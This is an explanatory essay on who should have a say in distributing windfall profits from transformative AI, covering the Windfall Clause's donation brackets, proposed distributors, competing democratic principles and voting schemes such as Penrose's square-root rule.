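# Who should have a say in distributing the gains from transformative AI, and how that say can change over time

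## What is an AI windfall arrangement, and where can people have a say in it?

An AI windfall arrangement is a binding plan to share very large gains from artificial intelligence with people who do not own the companies that earn them. Most such plans concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. If machines take over most paid work, income that now goes to workers could go to the machines' owners, and a few firms might collect a larger share of world output than any company ever has. Economists disagree about how likely this is. Under a windfall arrangement, a firm or a government promises in advance to give up part of any such gains, and somebody has to decide where the money goes.

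Who should decide who benefits is now a practical question. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI had resolved who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI has its own foundation and has also proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or payments to citizens. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2020, set the terms of this discussion.

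### The Windfall Clause

The idea goes back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought a firm could still pay its shareholders as usual from profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and promise any profits above it to all of humanity, divided equally or by some other universal moral criterion. Few firms would expect to reach the ceiling, so the promise would cost them almost nothing.

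O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned this suggestion into the outline of a contract. One party is the signatory, a firm that agrees to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The other is the distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The size of the donation depends on the firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and the scale works like income tax brackets:

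| Yearly profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so the total owed never jumps when a firm crosses a line, and a firm always keeps more by earning more. The Clause sets its bands as shares of world output because a profit that looks colossal today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. In 2018, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm above the 0.1% line. Apple, at about 0.06%, would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had passed 1%, the level they treat as a true windfall. The band below that is still charged 1%, which roughly matches what a large American company already gives to charity. This charge gives the distributor practice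 while the sums are modest, and a firm that has been paying for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

In the worked example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when a forecast puts gross world product at $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total, it owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under a tenth of its profit.

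A firm might sign partly because the promise has a low expected cost at the time of signing. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that position by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low figure also supports their legal argument that American courts should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost when they made it. Once a firm can see the windfall coming, the promise becomes expensive and the firm has a strong reason to refuse. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a sharing scheme works as insurance for everybody else while nobody knows who will build advanced AI, or where, and that most people would prefer a sure moderate share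 to a gamble on an enormous one.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* mainly criticizes the Clause for taking effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that a firm that owed windfall money would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might use that power to find loopholes, win lawsuits or pressure judges and lawmakers. They are not very confident that firms should adopt the Clause, and offer it largely to start a discussion.

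### One sum, several ways to divide it

They also leave open whether to divide the money equally among states, divide it equally among people, or give more (or faster) help to poorer states. The choice greatly affects how much each person would get. Using today's populations for simplicity, dividing the $488.12 billion equally among about 8.2 billion people would give each person roughly $60. Dividing it equally among the 193 member states of the United Nations would give each state about $2.5 billion. That is less than $2 per person in India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, and about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of roughly 10,000. Giving the whole sum to the poorest tenth of humanity would provide about $600 each.

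The rule chosen may depend on who chooses it. The average UN member has around 42 million people. Most states are smaller than that and would gain more from equal shares per state than from equal shares per person, but most people live in larger states and would lose. An assembly with one vote per state therefore has a reason to prefer equal shares per state, while one with votes weighted by population has a reason to prefer equal shares per person. A board of development economists might well reject both rules and send the money wherever it does the most good. Even if no one involved is corrupt, the choice between the two equal-share rules changes the share of a person in Tuvalu by a factor of about four thousand.

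### Four aims that pull apart

O'Keefe and colleagues set four aims for a distributor: effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and firm buy-in. They define effectiveness most broadly as doing the most expected good per dollar, and more narrowly as offsetting harms from AI itself, such as unemployment. Accountability covers safeguards against self-serving or parochial spending, including written reasons for key decisions, a rule that at least two people approve every transaction, legal duties on the decision-makers and outside review. Firm buy-in means companies must be willing to sign, perhaps in return for public credit or some influence over the spending.

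Legitimacy is the aim that bears most directly on who gets a say, and it has two meanings in this work. The 2020 report argues that because the Clause exists to benefit all people, all people should have some voice in it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version, describes legitimacy as people feeling that the money is distributed fairly and for the common good. An arrangement can meet the second meaning without meeting the first. For example, a generous cash payment that a few trustees designed in private might feel fair to nearly everyone, even though the public had no voice in it.

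Effectiveness and legitimacy conflict over which countries get the money. The cheapest ways to save or improve lives are mostly in the poorest countries, and residents of other countries may object to getting nothing. To win political support, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a fixed yearly amount for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population. Some of that money would be poorly spent by their own measure of good per dollar. Cash grants could create a similar conflict, because a worldwide vote might favour them even though the charity evaluator GiveWell, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, had found several health programmes, including malaria prevention, more cost-effective.

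A cap on the size of any one grant limits the damage a bribed official can do, but it also slows the response to an emergency, so O'Keefe and colleagues would let a supermajority lift the cap.

The tension over firms looks hardest to resolve, because there is no money to distribute unless firms sign. The Clause is partly meant to loosen powerful actors' control over the windfall, yet a share of that control is one of the inducements offered to firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a mathematical model of firms competing to build transformative AI. The model includes "donation enmity", meaning how much a firm minds giving its profits away, which depends on the mechanism that allocates the money. If real firms behave the same way, any increase in public control could lead some firms not to sign.

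### Three possible distributors

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three distributors and stress that none is a finished plan. The distributors differ sharply in who would have input, meaning any recognised way to influence a distribution decision.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grantmaker run by specialists in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would fund only highly cost-effective projects. Most of the controls on these managers are internal. Several managers, or a majority, would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Managers would also come from different countries so that no one state could pressure them all. As an external control, the fund's charter could give a third party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they strayed from the fund's purpose. The people the projects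 serve have no formal role. The sketch of the fund also doesn't specify who appoints the managers, which is a large gap because whoever appoints them would have the most influence over such a fund.

The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees would pay money out or invest it for later beneficiaries, under the ordinary legal duties that trustees owe. O'Keefe and colleagues call this democratic distribution, but it is democratic mostly in that everyone gets an equal share. Beneficiaries would not elect the trustees, though they could enforce the trustees' duties through the usual legal means. They might also get a vote on one matter, whether the trust should buy the firm or some of its assets. It is odd that this would be their only vote, since the purchase would send part of the windfall back to the investors of the firm that donated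 it.

A real organisation has since taken the name. In the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk, the researcher Anna Yelizarova presented a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the minimum income. How to govern it was still under study. Yelizarova also argues for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*. The IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a conference profile of the organisation's chief executive, describes the organisation as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and institutions prepare for the economic effects of AI.

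The AI for Good Fund would spend the windfall on using AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and the environment that UN member states adopted in 2015. Specialist teams, or "pods", would each take a field such as health or infrastructure and choose their own projects after consulting experts. An Oversight Body would create, fund, merge and close pods. Its board might include national governments, AI firms, development experts and democratically elected representatives, the widest range of voices of the three funds. Each group's influence would depend on its number of seats and the voting rule, and the sketch specifies neither. Elected representatives with two of twenty seats, for example, could air their views but would have little power over decisions. The pods might also need the donor firm's own AI, which would create a conflict of interest. O'Keefe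 and colleagues would let the firm donate its AI in kind and deduct the value from what it owes, but only when a pod asks for it.

### What there is to decide, and how strong a say can be

A windfall arrangement involves four decisions in which the public could have a say: how much the firm pays in, who may receive money, what the money is spent on, and who may change the rules. Someone can have a strong say in one of these decisions and none in the others.

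The amount is decided first, and under the Clause the firm and the drafters of the contract fix it at signing. Outsiders can campaign, and O'Keefe and colleagues want a wide range of experts and stakeholders to help design the scale, but only the contracting parties have a formal vote. This leads to the most common objection to the scheme, that governments should simply tax the windfall, since voters can remove the legislature that sets a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that democratic measures are often more legitimate than private ones, but they reply that persuading a few firms is easier than winning political majorities, and that a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that levies it. Both replies seem right, but neither gives voters a say in the Clause. The drafters could offer a say to anyone, though the Clause gives outsiders none by default, while a tax gives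 one only to the electorate of the firm's home country.

The sketches differ in who chooses the recipients and who decides how the money is spent. The Windfall Trust's founding document makes everyone a beneficiary, and its trustees choose between payments now and investment for later. In the expert fund, the managers decide who benefits and how, project by project. The AI for Good Fund takes its goals from an agreement among states, so governments shape the spending before the board first meets.

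O'Keefe and colleagues give the least attention to how the rules could change. They expect the AI for Good Fund to move on to other widely agreed goals as the world meets the present ones. To guard against a corrupt Windfall Trust, they would set up several in different countries, with a way to cut off any that becomes corrupt. They also think a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause so that firms don't pay twice, but a poorly designed national tax should not. Since no drafter can write that distinction into a contract decades ahead, they propose an independent global body to rule on it when a firm applies. This body could end the whole arrangement, but the proposal also leaves its membership unspecified.

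Input also varies in strength. The forms below all appear somewhere in the proposals of O'Keefe and colleagues.

| Form of input | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Offer views that the decision-makers may ignore | Experts advise a pod in the AI for Good Fund |
| Vote | Choose decision-makers or approve a proposal | The public elects some of the people who run a distributor |
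| Seat | Take part in making the decision | An elected representative sits on the Oversight Body |
| Veto | Stop a decision | A manager of the expert fund blocks a suspicious grant |
| Lawsuit | Ask a court to enforce the rules | A beneficiary challenges the trustees |

This order is only rough. One seat on a twenty-member board may give people less influence than a consultation that the board has promised to answer in public. A veto lets people block a bad grant, but not choose a better one. Lawsuits are powerful but narrow. A court can find that trustees broke their duties, but it will not ordinarily rule that malaria nets would have been a better use of the money than giving people cash.

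Even consultation raises the question of who takes part. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI* that people who join open participatory exercises mostly select themselves, which weakens any claim that the results represent the public's views. They see more promise in sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery so that the group mirrors the population, with experts available to inform its discussions. Such a group can sit at almost any point on the scale. Its role is consultative if the distributor merely receives its report, but it is in charge if the charter binds the distributor to follow that report.

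Having a say is different from receiving a benefit. Seger and colleagues call the first the democratisation of AI governance and the second the democratisation of AI profits. A villager whose clinic runs on a grant from the expert fund benefits but has no say, while a delegate from a rich country on the Oversight Body may have a say but receive no money. Control of the AI itself is a separate matter, which O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately leave out. If a firm hands over shares instead of cash, they want the shares to carry no votes.

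Seger and colleagues give priority to governance, meaning the influence that affected people have over the decision, because they think sharing profits is desirable only so far as it reflects those people's interests and values. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* similarly argues that deliberative public input should shape the trade-offs in current wealth-sharing plans. Bostrom and colleagues start from the benefit instead. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but bears part of its risk, and they argue that fairness entitles her to a commensurate part of the gains. That is a good argument for sending her money, but it does not yet show that she should have a vote on the distributor's board, because a payment would benefit her whether or not anyone had asked her opinion.

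## Who has a claim to be heard?

There are six main grounds for giving a person a say in the decision, as distinct from giving her money: the decision affects her, she bore some of the risk of AI development, she contributed to the technology, she needs the money, she lives under the authority that decides, or she owned or gave the wealth being distributed.

Four imaginary people illustrate the differences. One owns shares in an AI firm that has signed a Windfall Clause and now earns a windfall. One did office work in Ohio until AI took over her job. One lives in Nairobi and labels data, sorting and tagging text and images used to train AI models. The last grows food for her family in rural Malawi and has no internet access.

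### The all-affected principle

Fung and Gray (2024) define the all-affected principle as the view that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Roman private law had a version of this principle, "what touches all must be approved by all". Supporters usually argue that people have an interest in controlling what happens to their own lives, and that everyone's interest counts equally. They also argue that people generally judge their own interests better than others do and defend them more reliably, so a share in the decision protects them better than someone else's goodwill.

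The principle appeals to democratic theorists partly because it appears to solve the boundary problem, which is how to decide who belongs to the group that decides. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) notes that the classic works on democracy paid this problem surprisingly little attention. A vote cannot solve it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose a distributor wants to hold a ballot on whether the firm's shareholders or all the world's adults should elect its board. Each group would probably vote to give itself the power, and each result would be democratic within its own electorate. Holding an earlier ballot to choose between the two electorates would raise the same problem again.

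*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) argues that the all-affected principle can determine who has a claim to be heard, but only in a very expansive form. The obvious reading, which gives a vote to those whom the decision actually affects, is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome and the outcome depends on who votes. If a board of rich-country delegates rejects a grant for irrigation in Malawi, farmers there carry on as before, so on this reading they were unaffected and had no claim to a vote. Yet if they had voted, the grant might have been approved. Counting everyone whom either outcome could affect helps, but who counts then depends on which options are put to a vote. If the only options are two retraining schemes in Ohio, neither affects the farmers, so they have no claim to a vote, though they would if irrigation were an option.

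In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) gives a say to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That includes almost everyone for almost every decision, even people not yet born, who cannot vote, and he concludes that an ideal democracy would be worldwide. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because voters with nothing at stake vote at random and cancel each other out. This works only if people vote purely on their own interests. Voters with no stake in an irrigation grant might well vote for their country's allies, or for a region they had just seen on the news, and those votes would not cancel out. Goodin grants that a world democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited.

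Everyone has an interest in where a windfall fund's money goes, because it could go anywhere and a dollar spent in one place can't be spent elsewhere. A worldwide electorate is therefore much less strange for such a fund than it is in general. Critics often treat that electorate as proof that the principle has gone wrong, since a rule that puts everybody into every electorate draws no boundaries.

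A stronger objection to the principle is that a decision can deeply affect people without giving them a claim to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a woman choosing whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she turns down, but doesn't owe them a vote. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), by the philosopher Laura Valentini, adds that a university's hiring decision greatly affects the candidates, but that it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. Defenders reply that the principle applies only where nobody has a right to decide alone. That reply seems fair for money that a firm has already handed over. But Valentini also thinks that being affected generally gives people a claim to have their interests taken into account, not a claim to take part. A board of experts could satisfy that claim by carefully weighing the farmer's interests.

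Whether that is enough depends on how far people without a vote can trust those who have one. Goodin's chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) describes a discouraging case from Britain. Before the Reform Act of 1832, which gave many middle-class men the vote, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected the new voters to help working people win it too. Once the new voters had the vote, they tended to defend the institutions they had attacked.

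*Defining the demos*, by the political theorist Ben Saunders, argues that outsiders need no vote if they are protected from harm. A group may then run its own affairs as it likes, provided it does not harm others. This rule would help the farmer if an AI firm damaged her livelihood, but not if a fund passed her over, because withholding a gift is not ordinarily a harm.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

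In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving people power in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. They measure stakes by human flourishing, so neither large sums of money nor strong feelings are enough to give someone a large stake. A shareholder with $50 million who might lose $10,000 has less at stake than a farmer who might gain $600. They think this shows equal respect better than equal votes do, which let people with little at stake overrule people with a great deal at stake.

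The worked example of the Clause shows how much the weights can matter. Its $488 billion would give everyone about $60, or the poorest tenth of humanity about $600 each. Suppose ten people represent humanity, with one farmer living on $700 a year and nine others on $10,000 each. Suppose also that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10% raise adds as much to a poor person's wellbeing as to a rich person's. If everyone has one vote and votes for their own gain, the equal split wins nine to one. If each vote is instead weighted by how much the choice affects the voter's wellbeing, the result reverses. The farmer would have either $1,300 or $760, a difference in wellbeing of ln(1,300/760), or about 0.54. For each of the others the difference is ln(10,060/10,000), or about 0.006, which adds up to 0.054 for all nine, so giving the money to the poorest tenth wins by about ten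 to one.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if each vote is weighted by how much wellbeing the voter stands to gain or lose, the side with more weight always favours the option with the larger total wellbeing. This is because comparing the two sides amounts to adding up the gains and subtracting the losses. In their version, a gain can also count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Weighting votes this way also prevents the cycles that can occur under majority voting, where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

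An official who knew everyone's gains well enough to set the proof's weights could skip the vote and pick the better option. Rougher weights, such as extra votes for people below a poverty line, would need less information. Asking people to state their own stakes would not work because, as Goodin points out, they would exaggerate to get more votes.

Goodin prefers to give each person one vote for a body that handles many different matters, so that a person with little at stake in one decision has a lot at stake in another. He doubts this would work for a school board or a water board. A windfall distributor seems to have the same problem, because it decides who gets money, and the farmer has more at stake than the shareholder in nearly all its decisions.

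Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that a full version of the principle must specify whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones. Another chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* counts only essential interests, such as food, education and security, not trivial ones, such as seeing a new film. People with more at stake have a stronger claim to be heard, but not always to a vote. They might instead get legal standing (the right to bring a particular complaint to court) or representation by an advocacy group.

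### People under the same authority

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom an authority commands or coerces. Its defenders argue that forcing people to obey rules they had no part in making fails to respect them as equals. Under this principle, US citizens have a strong claim to a say over any tax on AI profits, but hardly anyone has a claim over a private distributor, because it gives money away and commands nobody. If the distributor attached conditions, such as keeping children in school, a family that depended on the payments might find those conditions very hard to refuse, but a conditional gift is not usually coercion.

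Valentini doubts that subjection is a general ground for a vote, even in politics. A householder may have the police keep out an intruder without giving the intruder a say, and a teacher's authority over her pupils does not depend on their consent. People who lose a vote must still obey rules they reject, so it is hard to see how voting preserves their autonomy. Valentini thinks a vote more likely expresses their equal status and gives them some sense of ownership.

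The principle also does not reliably keep electorates small. Goodin notes that states claim the power to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, which makes many foreigners subject to their laws. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) suggests treating subjection as one form of being affected, and this seems right. Coercion is a particularly serious way to affect someone, but a fund can change a person's life without coercing them.

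Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both principles unsatisfactory. He would settle three questions together: who takes part, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues are on the agenda. This approach is useful for a windfall because people with no seat on a trust's board lose little if the charter already fixes equal payments, but far more if the board may choose between malaria nets in Malawi and retraining in Ohio.

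### Risk and contribution

AI developers expose everyone, without asking, to some chance of unemployment, upheaval or worse. If people who impose risks for profit owe something to those who bear them, everyone has a claim. O'Keefe and colleagues describe windfall payments as a kind of "unemployability insurance". The office worker's loss is the easiest to see, but the farmer may lose too if a garment factory that would have hired the farmer's children never opens. O'Keefe and colleagues quote research suggesting that new technologies erode poor countries' advantage in labour-intensive manufacturing.

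Compensation might settle this debt in full, though. A driver who injures a pedestrian owes her money, but she gets no vote on how he spends the rest of his income. One reply is that the driver should not set the amount alone. Another is that no payment makes up for a risk of death, because a person who dies cannot receive it. Both are good points, but they mostly support a say in how much risk developers may take and how much they must pay. They give less support to a say in how the gains are spent, such as whether to fund malaria nets or retraining.

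The contribution argument starts from the fact that AI firms did not create their products alone. Their models learned from other people's writing, and workers such as the labeller in Nairobi prepared the data. Governments paid for basic research and trained the engineers, and O'Keefe and colleagues think it appropriate for the public to recoup some of that investment. As a precedent, they mention that American cities that help pay for a sports arena sometimes require a share of the proceeds if the team's owner later sells at a windfall price. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) goes further and bases one universal claim to benefit on a "global tree of knowledge", the collective practice through which people create knowledge.

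People who labelled data or wrote text used to train a model may have a claim to be heard, even though helping to make a product does not usually give someone a say in how it is used. Labellers received a wage, but some may have accepted it because they had few alternatives. Someone who wrote a forum post years ago lost nothing when a model learned from it, but most writers never had a chance to bargain. The model would not exist without their combined writing, even though no single post matters much to it.

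I find the unequal size of the contributions a harder problem.

Suppose a model learned from ten trillion words and the whole $488 billion went to their authors at an equal rate per word. A blogger with 100,000 words in the training data would receive about $4,900, about eighty times what each person would get from an equal worldwide split, and the farmer would receive nothing. A claim based on the tree of knowledge would include the farmer, but it would give the labeller and the blogger no stronger claim than anyone else. An argument based on a worldwide contribution can also be used to support payments within one country. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* traces AI to the collective knowledge of humanity, yet the direct payments it describes would go to people in America.

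### Need and ownership

Need gives the farmer her strongest claim to money, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Need is a less obvious reason to give her a say in how the money is distributed. Patients in an emergency room, for example, do not vote on whom the doctor sees first. The best argument that need also justifies a say is that poor people know things about their own lives that outsiders miss, such as whether a village needs a pump more than a clinic. This argument treats a say as a means to better spending, so it depends on whether the spending actually improves.

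Property supports control more directly, because owners may normally decide what happens to what they own. In Valentini's example, Marc chooses which charity receives his money, and forcing another one on him would violate his autonomy and defeat the purpose of a voluntary gift. By the same reasoning, a firm that earned a windfall should choose who receives it.

Under the Clause, however, the firm makes its free choice when it signs. By the time the profits arrive, it owes the money, and debtors do not decide how creditors spend the repayment. Before signing, the firm could still bargain for conditions or a board seat, just as Marc could give to a hospital on condition that it build a children's ward.

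The shareholder's personal claim is weaker than the firm's. Directors sign the Clause, and anyone who bought shares afterwards should have paid a price that reflected it, so they gave up little or nothing. Not all shareholders are rich. The office worker, for example, may own a tiny part of the firm through her pension.

Valentini's discussion of Brexit suggests that people can also gain a claim to be heard by relying on an arrangement already in place. She is an Italian who lived in Britain during the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which most residents from other EU countries could not vote. She suggests that this seemed unfair partly because they had moved to Britain on terms that the vote then changed, though she admits that member states always had the right to leave. Similarly, someone who had planned her life around a promised windfall payment would have a claim to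 be heard before trustees cut it, even if she had none when they wrote the rules.

### National and global claims

US citizens have unique leverage over American AI firms because their representatives can tax the profits and regulate the models. They also have a good claim to decide how their government uses its share of the gains, both because they are subject to its decisions and because their taxes helped pay for the research. But the losses and risks also reach people in other countries, whose governments mostly lack the power to tax American firms. Those governments would need to find their own ways to tax a successful firm, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that some could not.

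Goodin thinks national electorates once made sense because neighbours were more likely to deal with each other than with strangers, and did so more often, more deeply and on more matters. Distance is now a much poorer guide to who affects whom. He would add a tier of limited authority above the state, where people could vote on matters that affect them across borders, and leave local matters to local voters.

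Defenders of national democracy reply that democracy depends on solidarity and political equality, and that a worldwide electorate would be too large and unstable to sustain them. This is a serious objection to a world parliament, but a weaker one to a fund that makes no laws and could start with a few narrow powers.

Sharing AI's gains globally can leave the distribution of power unchanged. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note that in global health, poorer countries have shared genetic resources for research but usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that the United States and China will use AI benefits to win allies, much as they use foreign aid. Poorer countries also want control over AI and the ability to build their own AI economies, which cash alone would not give them. Wiaterek and Snoeij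 suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, might have enough leverage to demand better terms. Kenya and Malawi have much less leverage and would gain only if India bargained for other countries too.

### The case for letting experts decide

The ten-person vote is also an argument for letting experts decide. With equal votes and self-interested voters, the farmer gets $60. A board that did the most good could give her $600, so she might reasonably prefer it even though she cannot elect it. Real governments are often self-interested, like the nine other voters. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that states tend to fund projects at home over projects abroad that would do more good per dollar.

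Wide participation also costs money. At a hypothetical $5 a voter, a yearly ballot of 5.5 billion adults would cost $27.5 billion. In the Clause's worked example, a firm whose profit had just reached 1% of world output would owe a donation of about $24 billion, which is less than the ballot would cost.

Still, experts can answer only part of the question. Health economists can estimate how many lives malaria nets save per dollar, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a child's life in Malawi against a secure income for a family in Ohio. The farmer also gets the $600 only if the board sticks to its purpose when its donors or their governments want something else. And voters may be more generous than the example assumes. A reasonable compromise would let a broad group choose the aims and experts choose the projects, though most members of a group that mirrored the world's population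 would still be richer than the farmer.

### How the claims compare, and who gets heard

| Ground | Shareholder | US office worker | Kenyan data labeller | Farmer in Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the spending | Slightly | Yes, if she needs support | Yes | Yes, probably the most |
| Bore risk | Yes, with profits in return | Yes, and lost her job | Yes, and may lose her work | Yes |
| Contributed | Capital, if she bought new shares | Taxes and perhaps writing | Labour, for a wage | Only through shared human knowledge |
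| Need | Little or none | Some | Considerable | Greatest |
| Subject to the authority | To US law, if she lives there | To US law | Hardly | Hardly |
| Owned or gave the wealth | Yes, if she held shares at signing | Perhaps, through a pension | No | No |

Being affected and bearing risk are the only grounds that clearly give all four people a claim. Who comes first depends largely on the ground chosen. The office worker has the clearest loss, the labeller the most direct contribution of work, the farmer the greatest need, and the shareholder the only strong claim from ownership. Need and stake-weighted voting both put the farmer ahead of the shareholder, while ownership reverses the order. The case for giving the shareholder priority therefore depends largely on whether the money still belongs to the firm in any morally important sense after it has signed.

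The people with the best moral claims are not always the ones who get heard. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed stakeholder salience theory, which holds that managers pay more attention to people who seem to have more of three attributes: power to influence the firm, legitimacy (a claim that others regard as proper) and urgency (a claim that is important to the person and cannot wait). The theory describes whom managers notice, and managers can misjudge all three attributes. Some later scholars have argued that urgency does not help identify stakeholders and that moral legitimacy matters most.

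The shareholder has power and legitimacy, so managers will listen to her, especially when she has an urgent complaint. The office worker has an urgent claim that many people would regard as legitimate, and her vote in US elections gives her some power. The labeller's claim may be just as urgent and legitimate, but she has little power unless she can organise with other workers or find a court willing to hear her. The farmer has no power over the company and cannot press a demand on it because she has never heard of it. Its managers may not think of her as a stakeholder.

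Mitchell, Agle and Wood call people with legitimate and urgent claims but no power "dependent" stakeholders. Their example is the residents of the Alaskan coast, who had to rely on more powerful allies or the company's goodwill after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The farmer would also need an ally, such as her government or a charity, or else a charter that reserves a place for people like her.

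## How can billions of people, and people not yet born, be represented?

A charter that reserves a place for people like the farmer in Malawi must also specify who fills it. Eight billion people cannot sit on a board, so any method has to either pick a few of them to decide or combine small amounts of input from many. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a serious but worthwhile challenge. Besides elections and lawsuits, they suggest giving intergovernmental organisations some influence and using new ways of finding consensus, but they do not choose among these methods.

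### Popular election

Adults worldwide would elect the distributor's board, which would decide how to spend the money. With 100 seats and about 5.5 billion adults, each seat would represent about 55 million adults. Malawi has perhaps 11 million adults, so the farmer would share her representative with voters in several other countries.

Bigger constituencies with several seats would represent minorities better. Under the single transferable vote, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota. To find the quota, officials divide the number of votes by one more than the number of seats, round down, and add one. A group that ranks the same candidates at the top therefore needs just over a tenth of the votes to win one of nine seats, but more than half to win a single-seat constituency.

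The counting method can also change the result. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) gives an example in which eleven voters rank four options. One option beats each of the others head to head. Another wins if each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. A third wins if officials repeatedly drop the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes. If the options were cash, clinics, irrigation and retraining, whoever chose the counting method could have picked the winner. But such splits seem to be rare. In about 3,000 real elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia, the head-to-head and elimination methods agreed more than 99% of the time.

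A worldwide election has worse problems than counting the votes. Equal votes ignore how much each voter has at stake, which is why the farmer lost the ten-person vote nine to one. An honest election also needs an accurate voter roll, a secret ballot and candidates who can campaign without being imprisoned. Many governments would not allow this, and would in effect choose the winner in their countries themselves.

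### Delegation by governments

Letting each government appoint a delegate would be far cheaper, because governments already have diplomats and budgets. The delegates could decide anything from the fund's broad aims to single grants. The drafters would need to decide how many votes each delegate casts, and the usual options are one vote per state or votes in proportion to population. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose suggested a rule between the two, which gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

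Penrose's argument starts with the chance that one citizen's vote decides the result. Suppose each country holds a yes-or-no vote, and its delegate then casts all of the country's votes for the side that won. A citizen's vote matters only if everyone else in the country is tied. If each of *n* citizens votes as if by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(π*n*)). That is about 1 in 125 for Tuvalu's 10,000 people and 1 in 48,000 for India's 1.46 billion. India has about 146,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but an Indian voter is only about 380 times less likely to break a tie. Giving India's delegate about 380 times as many votes as Tuvalu's would make up for this.

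The table sets Tuvalu's votes at one under every rule.

| Country | Population | One vote per state | One vote per person | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malawi | 22 million | 1 | 2,200 | 47 |
| United States | 345 million | 1 | 34,500 | 186 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1 | 146,000 | 382 |

Among the 193 UN member states, India would have about 0.5% of the votes if each state had one vote, 18% if each person had one, and roughly 5% under the square-root rule, which makes each state's votes proportional to the square root of its population.

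The argument's weak point is its assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. People in the same country read the same news and often want the same things, so national votes are rarely as close as millions of coin tosses would be. If whole countries lean one way, the chance of a tie falls roughly in proportion to population, and the same argument then supports giving each country votes in proportion to its population. A country's power can also exceed its share of the votes. If only the four countries in the table had delegates, India would hold 382 of the 616 votes under the square-root rule, enough to win every decision that needed a simple majority.

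No weighting helps the farmer if her government would rather spend the money on something else. A delegate answers to the government that appointed him, and in many countries the people did not choose that government.

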